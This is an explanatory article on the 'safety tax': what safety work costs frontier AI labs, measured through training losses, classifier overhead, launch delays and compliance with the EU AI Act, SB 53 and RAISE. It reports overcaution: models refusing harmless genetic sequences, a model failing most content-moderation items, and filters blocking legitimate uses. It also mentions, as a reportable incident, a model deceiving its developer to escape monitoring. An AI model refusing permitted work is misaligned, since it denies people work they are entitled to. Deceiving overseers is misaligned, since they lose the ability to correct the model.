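# Safety taxes in AI governance: what safety requirements cost, and how the cost shapes competition and regulation

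## What is a safety tax on AI development?

A safety tax is the extra cost of developing or deploying an AI system safely, compared with building an equally capable system without safety precautions. Companies that make large AI models spend money, computing power and staff time training the models to behave as intended, testing them for dangerous abilities before release, protecting them from theft and watching for misuse after release. This work uses resources that could have gone into a more capable model or an earlier launch. The word "tax" is figurative because no government collects the money, though a government can raise the cost by making some of the work compulsory.

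The debate is mostly about frontier labs, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. They compete for the same customers, and a lab that takes more care than its rivals may lose some of them. The size of the safety tax therefore affects how much care labs take voluntarily and how they respond when legislators require more.

Much of the literature uses an older term, "alignment tax", for the part of the safety tax that comes from alignment, which means making a model reliably do what its developers intend. Some authors treat the two terms as synonyms, including contributors to LessWrong, an online forum with a long-running discussion of AI risk. In their entry on the subject, they also caution that "tax" can mislead, because the cost may be developer time, computing power or lost performance as well as money. Legal requirements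 can add to the safety tax without adding to the alignment tax. For example, a statute may require a lab to guard its models against theft or to report accidents, neither of which makes a model better aligned.

### Where the term comes from

According to Wiktionary, the earliest recorded use of *alignment tax* is in a 2019 talk by the computer scientist Paul Christiano, who credited the idea to the AI researcher and writer Eliezer Yudkowsky. Christiano described a tension between an AI that robustly tries to do what its user wants and one that is competent. The tax was the gap between the two, the cost "that I incur if I insist on alignment".

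Yudkowsky (2017) had already made a similar argument about time in *Aligning an AGI adds significant development time*. He argued that a careful project to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system with broad abilities at or above the human level, needs extra code and testing and cannot always take the fastest route. He imagined two projects with the same ideas and similar computing resources, one careful and one cutting every corner, and expected the careful one to take at least 50% longer or two years longer, whichever was less. He based this estimate on analogies to fields such as space probes, surgery and secure software, so it is a judgment, not a measurement. The comparison has lasted better than the estimate, because a safety tax only makes sense if everything else is held equal.

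*AI alignment landscape* (Christiano, 2019) divides making AI go well into three parts: alignment, competence, and coping with AI's effects on the world. Rohin Shah, another alignment researcher, commented that the tax applied only to alignment, but that coping with AI's effects would probably take extra work too. The broader term "safety tax" can include that work.

Christiano also distinguished two responses to the tax, paying it and reducing it, and the distinction is still used. Contributors to the EA Forum describe paying it as persuading individual developers to bear the tax, or helping a group of them coordinate to bear it together. Reducing it takes research. Researchers can improve algorithms that are already easy to align until they compete with the rest, or find ways to align the algorithms that developers use anyway. Reducing the tax also makes developers more willing to pay it,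 since a developer who would refuse to give up half of a model's performance might give up a twentieth without much argument.

### Between no tax and a total one

If there is no safety tax, an aligned system performs as well as an unaligned one, so nobody has a reason to deploy the unaligned one. If the tax is at its maximum, aligning a system makes it useless, so the only choice is between an unaligned AI and no AI. The LessWrong contributors expect the real tax to fall between these extremes, but do not argue for this at length.

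Testing takes up researchers' hours even when it finds no problem, so the safety tax can be zero only if some gain offsets those hours. Customers already pay for AI products that have gone through alignment training, which is hard to reconcile with a tax that wipes out all of a system's value. That evidence covers only present systems, and future ones could be harder to align.

*What Is the Alignment Tax?* (Young, 2026) expresses this scale mathematically, as a rate from 0, where safety and capability are independent, to 1, where any gain in safety reduces capability. A rate of 1 is milder than the maximum tax above, which means losing all capability. Young also allows for a "negative tax", where improving capability also makes the model safer. A 2023 paper by Kornai and colleagues, quoted in Wiktionary, goes further and proposes replacing the tax with a "safety dividend".

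### The forms the cost takes

Jan Leike, who then led the safety team at OpenAI, divided the alignment tax into a performance tax, a development tax and a time-to-deployment tax in *Distinguishing three alignment taxes* (Leike, 2022). The list is a good starting point, but it covers only alignment and needs additions to cover safety more broadly.

A performance tax is a drop in a model's performance on some task after alignment training. OpenAI saw this with InstructGPT, a version of its GPT-3 language model that it trained further on human feedback. Scores fell on some standard tests of question answering and translation, and OpenAI recovered most of the loss by mixing some of the original training text into the later training. Test scores are hard to translate into costs, however, because it is unclear how much three points on a translation test are worth.

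Leike therefore proposed converting lost performance into computing power. The tax is then the extra computation the aligned model needs, while answering, to do as well as the unaligned one. If it must always write two answers and keep the better, it uses twice the computation, and the tax is 100%. If it needs four answers on a tenth of all tasks, it writes three extra answers on those tasks, and the tax is 30%. (Leike's own figure for this case is 40%, which counts the first answer as an extra.) Developers can often make up for lower performance with extra computation, so they can choose which to accept.

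The development tax is what a firm spends on staff and equipment for safety work. This includes writing the training software, hiring people to rate the model's answers and paying for computation. Leike's rough guess for InstructGPT was 5–20% of GPT-3's development cost. The tax also includes outside audits and any documents and tests the law requires. A firm's compliance cost is what it spends to meet its legal duties, but only the part it would not have spent otherwise counts towards the safety tax.

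A lab's delay cost is what it loses by releasing a model later than it could have, even if the finished model is just as good. Leike reported that aligning GPT-3 took about nine months and that OpenAI could later do similar work within three because it reused data and code. Leike did not expect the saving to last, since techniques that work on today's models will at some point fail on more capable ones. Delay costs can be large for a business that depends on new products. Yeni Şafak's *Anthropic IPO faces commoditization risks* (2026), a news report on the prospectus for Anthropic's initial public offering, attributes more than 80% of the company's revenue in the latest quarter to models less than six months old. If such a lab delays a model by three months, it loses a large part of the period when the model earns the most.

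Sometimes a lab gives up a product altogether. OpenAI had planned to launch GPT-6.1 Astra in October 2026 but stopped the launch on safety grounds, the Swedish business site Dagens PS reported in *Anthropics prospekt innehåller både risker och krav på nya modeller* (2026). Safety budgets don't record this loss, which is the revenue from a model the lab has already paid to train.

Published figures on safety spending capture only part of the tax. About 6% of the computing power Anthropic used for AI research in one sample week in July went to safety work, according to *Anthropic warns AI may pose ‘existential risks to humanity’ in IPO filing* (Wang and Soni, 2026). Anthropic called its safety efforts "resource-intensive" in its IPO prospectus but did not disclose what it spends on safety research. The 6% leaves out salaries, delays and cancelled launches. It may also include work Anthropic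 would have done anyway, because the same training that makes a model safer can make it easier to sell.

### Total cost, relative cost and net cost

People who argue about whether safety is expensive often mean different things by cost. The total cost is everything labs give up for safety. The relative cost is how much more one lab gives up than its rivals do. The net cost is what a lab gives up minus what it gains itself from being safer.

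An invented example shows how much the first two can differ. Labs A, B and C have budgets of 100, 95 and 80 units of computing power, and the lab with the most computing power left after safety work builds the most capable model.

| Lab | Budget | Left if every lab spends 30% on safety | Left if only A spends 8% | Left if every lab spends 30 units |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 100 | 70 | 92 | 70 |
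| B | 95 | 66.5 | 95 | 65 |
| C | 80 | 56 | 80 | 50 |

When every lab spends 30% on safety, they spend 82.5 units in total, and A still leads, followed by B and C. When only A spends, at 8%, the total is 8 units, less than a tenth as much, but A loses the lead. The first case resembles a common rule, a requirement that binds every competing lab equally. The second is unilateral restraint, where one lab spends more on safety or slows down while its rivals remain free to choose. A common rule preserves the order only if it covers every lab. A fourth lab with 75 units, exempt from the 30% rule and spending nothing on safety, would overtake all three.

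Leike also argued that a performance tax of even 10% might be prohibitive in a real market if a company's competitors don't bear it, because customers who use models through an API can easily switch suppliers. His example was DALL·E 2, an image generator that OpenAI launched with cautious safeguards that blocked some legitimate uses. Stable Diffusion and Midjourney launched with fewer safeguards and attracted more users. Leike conceded that the products differed in other ways too, so the example doesn't prove that OpenAI lost the market because of its safeguards.

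A lab can sometimes bear a much higher safety tax on AI systems it uses internally, because they don't compete for customers and the cost being taxed is small. Suppose a lab uses AI systems to do safety research for its next model, and this research would take 1% of the cost of developing that model. Leike calculated that a 1,000% tax on the research would raise its share to only 11%.

Anthropic warned investors that its models might improve more slowly than those of rivals who accept no comparable limits, Yeni Şafak reports. A prospectus lists whatever might hurt shareholders, so the warning is weak evidence of how large the effect is, but it does show that the company sees the problem as falling behind rivals. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (2026), took the whole document to mean that Anthropic will not slow frontier model development alone, and that it wants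 most measures to slow it to apply across the industry or not at all.

Net cost can be far below the other two, and sometimes below zero. InstructGPT is the standard example. Leike reported that, on prompts from OpenAI's users, people on average preferred a version with 1.3 billion parameters (the numbers adjusted during training) to a plain GPT-3 with 175 billion. Alignment training had made the model more useful, because a raw language model continues a text and does not reliably follow requests. But the comparison left out content restrictions, and a model that refuses legitimate requests may still lose customers.

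Safety work also saves a lab some later expense. Anthropic told investors that it may discover a model's abilities only after release, and may then have to "withdraw, retrain, or modify deployed models at significant expense", as quoted in The New Republic's *Anthropic’s Customers Are Also Its Test Subjects* (2026). In the example above, suppose that A's 8 units of safety work lower the chance of such a withdrawal by ten percentage points, and that a withdrawal would cost A 60 units. On average the work saves 6 units, so its net cost is 2. A still trails B when both models go on sale, because the saving comes later, if at all. It is unknown whether real savings are close to this size. Wang and Soni report that Anthropic said in its prospectus that it believes the market will reward safe systems, but also called the returns on its safety investments unclear.

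### Externalities, races and fixed costs

The net cost of safety work to a lab differs from its net cost to society when there are externalities, which are harms or benefits to others that a firm's choice causes but its own accounts leave out. Suppose the accident that would cost lab A 60 units would also cost outsiders 500. A's safety work is then worth 50 units on average to the outsiders, who pay nothing for it. A would lose 2 units by doing the work and might reasonably decline, although A and the outsiders together would gain 48.

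An accident at one AI lab can also harm its rivals. Anthropic warned that a serious incident at any frontier developer could damage the whole industry's reputation and bring sweeping regulation, according to Boston 25 News' *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include blowback from runaway AI* (2026). A lab that prevents an accident therefore also protects its competitors, who don't pay for that protection, while a careless lab puts them at risk.

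Competition can make matters worse through a race to the bottom, in which each competitor lowers its safety standard because the others do or might. Suppose A and B each spend 8 units on safety, which leaves A with 92 and B with 87. If B drops its safety work, it leads 95 to 92. If A then does the same, it leads again, 100 to 95, but neither is doing any safety work. Economists model this choice formally. *Compute pricing and the AI safety tax*, which summarizes a paper co-written by Robert Trager and Nicholas Emery-Xu, uses "safety tax" to mean the way spending on safety reduces performance. In its model, safety tends to be lower when competitors are evenly matched than when one is far ahead.

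A rule that applied to every lab would stop B's first move, but the burden on each lab would depend on the rule's form. With a fixed cost, shown in the last column of the table, every lab spends 30 units. That is 30% of A's budget and 37.5% of C's, and a newcomer with a budget of 25 could not comply. Real safety costs are partly fixed. Leike judged that most of the cost of developing InstructGPT did not depend on the size of the model, although labs with larger models have reason to spend more. Legislators can spare small developers by applying a legal duty only when training uses more than a set amount of computation, known as a compute threshold.

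## How much do technical safeguards and delays cost?

Researchers have directly measured several parts of the safety tax: the drop in a model's test scores from safety training, the computation that filters use, and the harmless requests that a model refuses. The cost of delay is harder to measure, but a lab's accounts allow a rough estimate. Labs face all of these costs even without a statute, which would add audits and paperwork.

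### Capability lost in safety training

Askell and colleagues first studied the alignment tax in 2021, according to *Mitigating Safety Tax via Distribution-Grounded Refinement in Large Reasoning Models* (2026). Ouyang and colleagues found only small performance losses in the 2022 InstructGPT paper. Safety training can reduce performance much more in newer "reasoning models", which, unlike those early models, write out a long chain of intermediate steps before answering.

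In *Safety Tax*, Huang, Hu and colleagues (2025) tested three 32-billion-parameter reasoning models: s1.1-32B, LIMO32B and a smaller model related to DeepSeek-R1. All three began as the same general-purpose model but differed in the data used to train them to reason. The researchers trained each one further on 1,000 harmful questions with example answers, going through the set five times.

They compared two sets of answers. DirectRefusal, which they built themselves, gives every question the same short line of thought and then a flat refusal. SafeChain, from another research group, contains long chains of reasoning. After training, the researchers put 1,000 new harmful questions to each model and used a separate moderation model to count the harmful answers. To measure reasoning they used two mathematics tests (AIME24 and MATH500) and GPQA, a set of doctoral-level science questions. These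 are the results for s1.1-32B:

| Stage of training | Average reasoning accuracy | Harmful answers |
|---|---|---|
| Before reasoning training | 40.8% | 16.7% |
| After reasoning training | 63.4% | 60.4% |
| After safety training with SafeChain | 56.3% | 30.8% |
| After safety training with DirectRefusal | 32.5% | 0.8% |

Training the model to reason had made it much less safe. DirectRefusal almost eliminated the harmful answers, but it reduced accuracy by 31 percentage points and left the model worse at reasoning than it was before the reasoning training. SafeChain halved the harmful answers and reduced accuracy by 7 points.

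The researchers reported only GPQA scores for the other two models. DirectRefusal lowered each model's score by about 15 points. With SafeChain, the DeepSeek model lost 1 point, but its harmful answers fell only from 50.7% to 42.1%. LIMO32B lost 8 points and became no safer, with harmful answers rising slightly from 29.5% to 30.5%. Huang and colleagues suspect that the DeepSeek model lost so little because a closely related model had written the SafeChain answers, so training on them required little change in how the DeepSeek model reasoned.

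Nearly all of the safety tax was lost performance, because the training itself took very little computing time. Safety training for s1.1-32B took 10 minutes with DirectRefusal and 15 with SafeChain, on eight high-end processors.

A frontier lab's models would probably lose less than these did. Huang and colleagues trained their models only on harmful questions, with no ordinary tasks, whereas OpenAI recovered most of InstructGPT's losses by mixing in ordinary text. DirectRefusal also trained the models to think briefly, which is a bad habit for a reasoning model. Some of the tests are small, too. AIME24 has 30 problems, so the fall from 40% to 30% with SafeChain is a difference of three problems. The SafeChain paper had reported that its data improved reasoning on some tests, but Huang and colleagues, who used a sample of that data, found the opposite.

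Later researchers have looked for safety methods that do less damage to a model's abilities. Some freeze the parameters that matter most for reasoning, and others build safety examples from text generated by an existing reasoning model. *Mitigating Safety Tax* also cites a study in which shorter chains of reasoning gave a better balance between safety and reasoning, which is hard to reconcile with the heavy losses from DirectRefusal's short chains. *SAVeR$^2$* (2026) applies reinforcement learning with automatically checkable rewards to examples of moderate difficulty, aiming to add safety without any loss of general ability.

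It is not clear that anyone has eliminated the tax. *A Comprehensive Survey on Trustworthiness in Reasoning with Large Language Models* (2025) concluded that the methods it reviewed reduce the tax but leave a slight loss. Young cites a 2026 method that lowered scores by less than 1% on most tests, with exceptions in mathematics and coding. The gap between that result and the 31-point loss suggests that the size of the tax depends heavily on how developers train their models.

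### Predicting the loss before training

Developers can measure the loss with test scores only after training. Young proposes a tax rate, from 0 to 1, that might let them estimate the loss beforehand from the model's internal states.

At each layer, a language model turns text into a long list of numbers, which describes a point in a space with many dimensions. Young assumes that moving the point in one direction makes the model safer, and that moving it in certain other directions makes the model better at particular tasks. Alignment training moves the point, and developers limit how far it moves by penalising the model during training for straying too far from its original behaviour. The safety gain is the distance the point moves along the safety direction, and the change in a capability is the distance it moves along that capability's direction.

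The tax rate for one capability is the square of the cosine of the angle between the safety direction and the capability direction. If the directions are at right angles, the rate is 0, so developers can improve safety without affecting the capability. With several capabilities, the rate is the squared length of the safety direction's projection onto the space that the capability directions span. This avoids counting the same overlap twice when two capabilities are similar.

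Suppose the angle is 120 degrees and the longest permitted move is 1 unit. The cosine is −0.5, so the tax rate is 0.25. Moving straight towards safety gains 1 unit of safety and loses half a unit of capability. Developers who refuse to lose any capability can still gain 0.87 units of safety, the square root of 1 − 0.25, by moving at a slant. If they accept a loss of a quarter of a unit of capability, they gain 0.96 units of safety. Gaining the last 0.04 units means losing another quarter of a unit of capability.

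The rate measures how closely safety and capability are linked, but not whether improving one helps or harms the other, because squaring the cosine removes its sign. An angle of 60 degrees also gives a rate of 0.25, yet at that angle a move towards safety *raises* capability by half a unit. Young describes a rate of 1 as meaning that any safety gain reduces capability. That is true if the two directions are opposite, but if they coincide, safety and capability rise together, which is an extreme case of what Young elsewhere calls a negative tax.

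Young's main prediction is that part of the safety tax shrinks as models gain dimensions. A model represents more features than it has dimensions, so it has to place some unrelated features close together, which makes some capabilities overlap with safety by accident. On Young's assumptions, the accidental part of the tax is roughly the number of these capabilities divided by the number of dimensions. A hundred of them would add about 0.1 to the tax rate in a model with 1,000 dimensions, and about 0.01 in a model with 10,000. But if the number of these capabilities grows as fast as the number of dimensions, a larger model doesn't reduce this part of the tax.

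Other overlaps come from the tasks themselves. Persuasive and manipulative writing both require knowing what the reader believes and which framing will move them. Advanced chemistry includes knowledge that helps people make dangerous compounds. Young expects this part of the tax to remain at any model size.

Developers could check the prediction by measuring the tax rate for each task across a family of models of different sizes. A rate that keeps falling as models get larger would suggest crowding, while one that levels off would suggest a real conflict. Young did not run this test or any other experiment. The theory covers only small changes to a model and only its average behaviour, so it does not give the tax for resisting deliberate attack, which Young expects to be higher. It also takes the safety direction as given, and a low tax is of little use if that direction is wrong.

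Young links the theory to earlier results as illustrations, not evidence. In one illustration, Young credits Huang and colleagues with showing that reasoning suffers more than other abilities, but their results cannot support that comparison because they tested only reasoning.

### Filters and wrongful refusals

Other safeguards operate while people use the model. AI companies run classifiers, smaller programs that check requests and answers and block the ones likely to help someone make, say, a chemical or biological weapon. Classifiers use computation on every exchange they check, and they sometimes block harmless requests.

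Anthropic has published both costs for two generations of its filters, in Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers*:

| Cost | First version, 2025 | New version, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Extra computation | 23.7% | about 1% |
| Harmless requests wrongly refused | 0.38% | 0.05% |

*Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), the paper on the first version, estimated the cost from how much text each classifier would have to read and write in 1,000 exchanges drawn at random from real use of Claude.ai. Of the new figures, the 1% is for Claude Opus 4.0, and the 0.05% is from a month of traffic on Claude Sonnet 4.5. The two columns are therefore not strictly comparable, though a difference in models is unlikely to explain a gap this wide.

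The added computation fell mainly because the more demanding classifier now processes very few exchanges. A lighter first check, which reuses calculations Claude has already made while processing the text, passes on only those that look suspicious. Anthropic had previously tried a classifier that processed every request together with its answer, which raised computation by 50%. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) reports a 40-fold saving over that earlier classifier. The saving over the first published version is about 24-fold.

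Anthropic's finances allow a rough estimate of what these percentages mean in money. Its run-rate revenue, recent revenue scaled up to a full year, was about $81 billion at the end of October 2026, according to NDTV Profit's *Anthropic Run-Rate Revenue Jumps $10B To $81B*. Its gross margin, the share of revenue left after the direct costs of serving customers, was 85% in the third quarter, according to Business Standard's *Anthropic's Q3 revenue jumps to $16.8 billion ahead of planned IPO*. Serving customers therefore costs about 15% of revenue. If all of that were computation and every exchange went through the filters, an overhead of 23.7% would cost roughly $2.9 billion a year, and an overhead of 1% about $120 million.

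The average refusal rate is now one harmless request in 2,000, which most customers would never notice, but refusals are not spread evenly. *BioFirewall* (2026) describes a test in which three Claude models screened genetic sequences, some of which coded for toxins. Claude Sonnet 5 refused 37.6% of the harmless sequences, Claude Opus 4.8 refused 6.6%, and Claude Haiku 4.5 refused none. The models themselves refused, without any separate filter, so these figures do not contradict Anthropic's 0.05%, but they show that a biologist can face a far higher tax than the average customer.

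People who work on online safety can have the same trouble, since their job is to look at harmful material. In tests for *GMP* (2026), a benchmark for content moderation, OpenAI's open-weight model GPT-oss 20B failed to respond to more than 90% of the items. *GMP* attributes this to safety tuning, though most of the failures were empty answers, some of which may have been technical faults. Whatever the cause, the researchers dropped the model from their main comparison, and a customer with the same results would have switched to a rival's model.

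A lab can shift some of this cost by checking who its customers are. Observer's *Dario Amodei Undeterred by Claude’s Growing Costs as Anthropic Begins IPO Journey* (2026) reports that Anthropic sells Claude Mythos 5.2 to vetted organisations in cybersecurity and biomedical research, and the same underlying model to everyone else as Claude Fable 5.2. Vetting also takes work, but that work falls on a small group of customers who have a strong reason to accept it.

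### What a month's delay costs

Anthropic's revenue is $81 billion a year, or $6.75 billion a month, which leaves $5.7 billion a month in gross profit at an 85% margin. A one-month delay to a new model would cost less than that, because customers would keep using the existing models and the lab would lose only the extra sales that the new model would have brought.

The size of those extra sales is a guess, but a starting point is October 2026, when Anthropic's run-rate revenue rose by about $10 billion. If a new model added the same amount and a delay made all of it arrive one month late, Anthropic would lose about $830 million in sales and $710 million in gross margin. The true figure could well be lower, because some of October's growth would have happened with the old models.

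The gross margin is a better guide to the loss than the operating margin, because Anthropic can't cut all its costs in line with its sales. NDTV Profit's *Anthropic S-1 Confronts Doomsday* explains that the company's revenue depends on how much customers use its models, while many of its infrastructure costs are fixed. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*, gives an adjusted operating margin of 15%. Using it would shrink the loss to $125 million, but would wrongly assume that all costs fall with sales.

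So far the example assumes that no rival takes advantage of the delay. Suppose instead that one launches a comparable model during that month and wins half of the $10 billion in new business. The delayed lab launches an equally good product a month late, so its loss depends on how long the rival keeps the customers it won.

| What happens during the delay | Gross margin lost |
|---|---|
| No rival launches | $0.7 billion |
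| A rival launches first and keeps half the new business for 3 months | $1.8 billion |
| A rival launches first and keeps half the new business for 3 years | $13.5 billion |

The last two cases differ only in how long the rival's lead lasts, yet one loss is more than seven times the other. If competitors can quickly copy a lead, being first is worth little, so a month of extra testing is fairly cheap. But if early customers stay for years, the same month may cost more than all other safeguards combined. Most of that larger loss is the rival's gain, and neither lab would have won the other's customers if both had waited a month.

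There is evidence for both kinds of lead. *Anthropic's Series H and Draft S-1 Point to a Bigger Shift*, a personal blog post by eido-askayo (2026), reports that Anthropic said in June 2026 that many other companies might have models as capable as Mythos within 6 to 12 months. Customers also seem to respond to quality within months. Anthropic's quarterly growth fell from 144% to 47% in the third quarter, which Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, attributed to a period when its models were weaker relative to those of OpenAI and others. Mowshowitz expected growth to recover after the release of Claude Opus 5.5. Nolan reports that price cuts and discounts reduced Anthropic's revenue growth by about $600 million in the same quarter. One would expect this if rivals' products were close substitutes.

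However, switching away from Anthropic is becoming more inconvenient for big customers. More than half of those that spent at least $100,000 over the year now use both its developer platform and one of its own applications, up from about 30% at the end of 2025, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic revised S-1*. Existing customers also spent about nine times as much as a year earlier, but this is weaker evidence of loyalty than it seems, because they may have increased their spending with Anthropic's rivals just as fast.

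On balance, the evidence supports the shorter lead, which implies a loss closer to $2 billion than to $13 billion. A lab can't be sure of that when it decides whether to delay, and may act on the larger figure.

### Safety work that pays for itself

Some safety work has a negative net cost, as InstructGPT's alignment training probably did. Customers want a model that follows instructions, reports honestly when it has failed and does not delete their files. They want this even more when the model works for hours unsupervised, so a lab that cared only about sales would still do much of this training.

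Other measures can also pay for themselves through the sales that trust brings in, if they are cheap enough. On the figures above, a filter that adds 1% to computation costs takes about 0.15% of revenue. At an 85% gross margin, it pays for itself if the reputation it earns raises sales by about 0.2%. The first version of Anthropic's filters would have needed an increase of about 4%. Nobody has published a measurement of how much filters raise sales, but 0.2% is a small increase, and winning a business customer that fears a scandal might easily provide it.

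Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, says the company has shown that it is possible to build carefully and succeed commercially, Observer reports. Its revenue in the third quarter of 2026 was about 12 times that of a year earlier, so care has clearly not prevented rapid growth. But no one knows how fast Anthropic would have grown had it been less careful, so it is unclear whether care helped. Amodei also wrote in September that AI developers must improve their models' capabilities more slowly, which suggests that the market does not already reward all the caution he thinks necessary.

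The market rewards safety poorly when it means turning customers away. Anthropic refused to give the military unrestricted access to its models and said the resulting dispute could put billions of dollars of revenue at risk, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic files confidentially for an IPO*. Mint's *Anthropic’s IPO prospectus by the head-spinning numbers* reports that the company also estimates that 5% to 7% of its 2026 revenue came from customers breaking its terms of service. Anthropic's revenue was $33 billion in the first nine months of the year, so perfect enforcement would have reduced it by about $1.7 billion to $2.3 billion. Not all of that counts as a safety tax, because some of those customers were probably rival labs training their own models on Claude's answers, and Anthropic has commercial reasons to stop them.

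Customers also have little reason to pay for protection against rare disasters. A hospital that buys an AI model can tell whether it summarises records accurately, but not whether the lab spent enough time checking that the model won't help someone make a weapon. Most of the people such a weapon would harm are not the lab's customers. Anthropic acknowledges in its prospectus that new models might arrive too quickly for it to evaluate and safeguard them properly, according to CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks*.

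Fear of ruin gives a lab some reason to do this testing anyway, but its shareholders cannot lose more than their shares are worth. The top of the price range for Anthropic's share offering valued the company at about $1 trillion. If an accident did $5 trillion of damage, other people would bear at least $4 trillion of it.

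## How much does it cost to comply with AI safety laws?

For a frontier lab, complying with AI safety laws probably costs millions of dollars a year, not billions. The published estimates are rough, and the best-known one, a 17% overhead from the EU's AI Act, does not apply to the models that frontier labs train. Labs also did much of this work before any law required it, so only part of the cost adds to the safety tax.

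### What the three laws require

The EU's AI Act, California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act all reserve their heaviest duties for developers of very large models.

In the EU, every company that puts a general-purpose AI model on the market must write technical documentation, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data, according to the European Commission's *General-purpose AI obligations under the AI Act*. Companies whose models carry "systemic risk" must also notify the Commission, assess and reduce the risks, and report serious incidents. The Commission's *General FAQ* explains that a model can be put in this class if its capabilities match or exceed those of the most advanced models. The Act uses the amount of computation in training as a test of those capabilities. These duties began on 2 August 2025, and the Commission gained the power to enforce them a year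 later, EUbusiness reports.

SB 53 applies to "frontier developers", meaning anyone who trains a model with more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations, counting later fine-tuning. Most of its duties fall on "large" frontier developers, whose revenue exceeded $500 million in the previous year. Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law?* estimates there are about five to eight of these, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Microsoft.

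California's SB 53, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), requires each large developer to publish and follow a safety framework. The framework must explain how the company assesses and reduces catastrophic risks, uses outside assessors and protects unreleased models from theft. A catastrophic risk is one that could contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The company must publish a summary of its risk assessments with each new model. It must also send the state a summary every three months of any assessment of risks from models it uses internally. It must give staff who work on these risks an anonymous way to raise concerns.

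A smaller developer above the compute threshold has much less to do. It must publish a short report with each model, covering matters such as intended uses and supported languages. It must also report serious incidents and must not retaliate against whistleblowers.

New York's lawmakers replaced much of the original RAISE Act with California's wording, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*. The amended version, the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, uses California's thresholds and requires almost the same framework and reports. It has no whistleblower section, but large developers must register with the state and renew every two years.

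| | EU AI Act | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compute threshold for the main duties | 10²⁵ operations | 10²⁶ operations | 10²⁶ operations |
| Revenue threshold for the heaviest duties | None | $500 million | $500 million |
| Deadline for reporting a serious incident | "Without undue delay" | 15 days | 72 hours |
| Maximum penalty | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | $1 million per violation | $1 million for the first violation, $3 million for each later one |
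| Start date | August 2025 | January 2026 | January 2027 |

New York's 72-hour deadline probably adds little to a lab's costs compared with California's 15-day one. Both states already require a developer to alert an appropriate authority within 24 hours if an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, and a lab that can meet that deadline already has staff on call who can meet a 72-hour one. New York's deadline is harder in another way. The 72 hours start once the lab knows enough to reasonably believe that an incident has occurred, which can be before it is sure of the facts.

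Few events will meet the states' definition, which excludes wrong answers and ordinary malfunctions. It covers, for example, a loss of control that injures someone, or a model deceiving its developer to escape monitoring in a way that materially raises catastrophic risk.

New York's Department of Financial Services also divides the cost of administering the law among large developers, so the state collects some of the safety tax. If that cost were $10 million a year and eight companies shared it equally, each would pay $1.25 million, which is more than the maximum fine for a first violation.

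### How much of this is new work?

Labs that already have similar policies need to do the least to comply. Brookings judged that much of SB 53 codifies what major companies already claimed to do, and Anthropic, which endorsed the law, said the requirements largely matched its own practice. Companies can also put the required information in the "system cards" they already publish with new models. A lab that has written a framework for California can use nearly the same document in New York.

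Neither California nor New York sets a minimum safety standard. Gluck notes in *Comparison of California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act* that neither law explicitly requires any particular test. Labs also don't have to wait before releasing a model, since they may publish their report on the day of release. The cost of compliance therefore depends heavily on what each lab promises in its framework. Promising two months of testing commits a lab to higher costs than promising two weeks. A lab can change its promise if it publishes the new framework and its reasons within 30 days.

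The law still adds costs beyond what labs already do voluntarily. A misleading statement about catastrophic risk can now lead to a penalty, so lawyers have reason to check documents that researchers once published on their own. Labs also have to keep records and file on time. In New York, a large developer must submit its summaries of internal risk within 30 days of the end of each quarter, according to National Law Review's *New York RAISE Act*.

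The EU can impose larger costs because it legally requires labs to reduce the risk, so a lab cannot lower its costs by promising less. The European Commission can demand access to a model to evaluate it, and *Article 101* lets it fine a company that refuses or that ignores a measure it has requested.

### What breaking the law can cost

Penalties affect whether a lab chooses to comply, though they are not part of the cost of compliance. The EU's maximum is €15 million or 3% of annual turnover, whichever is higher, so it grows with the company once turnover passes €500 million. For a company with annual turnover of $81 billion, Anthropic's run rate in October 2026, the maximum would be about $2.4 billion.

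At the same rate, Anthropic earns California's maximum penalty for one violation, $1 million, in about six and a half minutes. New York's original bill allowed penalties of $10 million and $30 million, but the amendment cut both by 90%, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*. New York can separately charge $1,000 a day for failing to register.

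Suppose a lab has promised a month of testing in its framework and skips the testing to launch on time. On the rough figures for Anthropic given earlier, the lab would avoid losing at least $0.7 billion in gross margin. California could fine it $1 million for each violation, so it would take fines for at least 700 violations to cancel the gain. The fine alone would not deter the lab, though bad publicity or a lawsuit after an accident might.

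Both states' penalty clauses cover only large developers. A smaller frontier developer with revenue of $400 million would break the law if it failed to report an incident, but it would not face these fines.

### The dispute over the 17% figure

The 17% figure comes from a 2020 study by the Brussels think tank CEPS and two consultancies, done to help the European Commission assess its planned law. The researchers estimated how much the proposed requirements would add to the cost of a "high-risk" AI system, one with a sensitive use such as assessing students or deciding who gets into a school. Their 17% estimate is for a company that didn't already meet any of the requirements.

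The Center for Data Innovation, another think tank, then published a much larger estimate for the whole economy. Its report, Mueller's *AI Act Would Cost the EU Economy €31 Billion Over 5 Years*, put the cost to European businesses at €10.9 billion a year by 2025. CEPS replied in *Clarifying the costs for the EU's AI Act* (2021) that the Center had probably multiplied the 17% by a high estimate of all AI investment in Europe. At 17%, a cost of €31 billion implies investment of about €182 billion over the five years.

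CEPS had two main objections to the €31 billion estimate. First, most of the costs would apply only to high-risk systems, which CEPS's study assumed to be 10% of all AI systems. This reduces the estimate to about €3.1 billion. Second, most companies already do some of what the law requires, such as checking that their systems are accurate. If they already did half of it (an illustrative figure), the extra cost would be about €1.6 billion.

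The 10% share of AI investment is an assumption. The Commission expected between 5% and 15%, which gives a cost of about €1.6 billion to €4.7 billion before allowing for existing practice. The Center argued that sectors making up about 35% of the economy were high-risk. CEPS answered that the law covers particular uses within a sector, not the whole sector. Even if 35% of AI investment went to high-risk systems, the cost would be about €11 billion, roughly a third of the Center's total.

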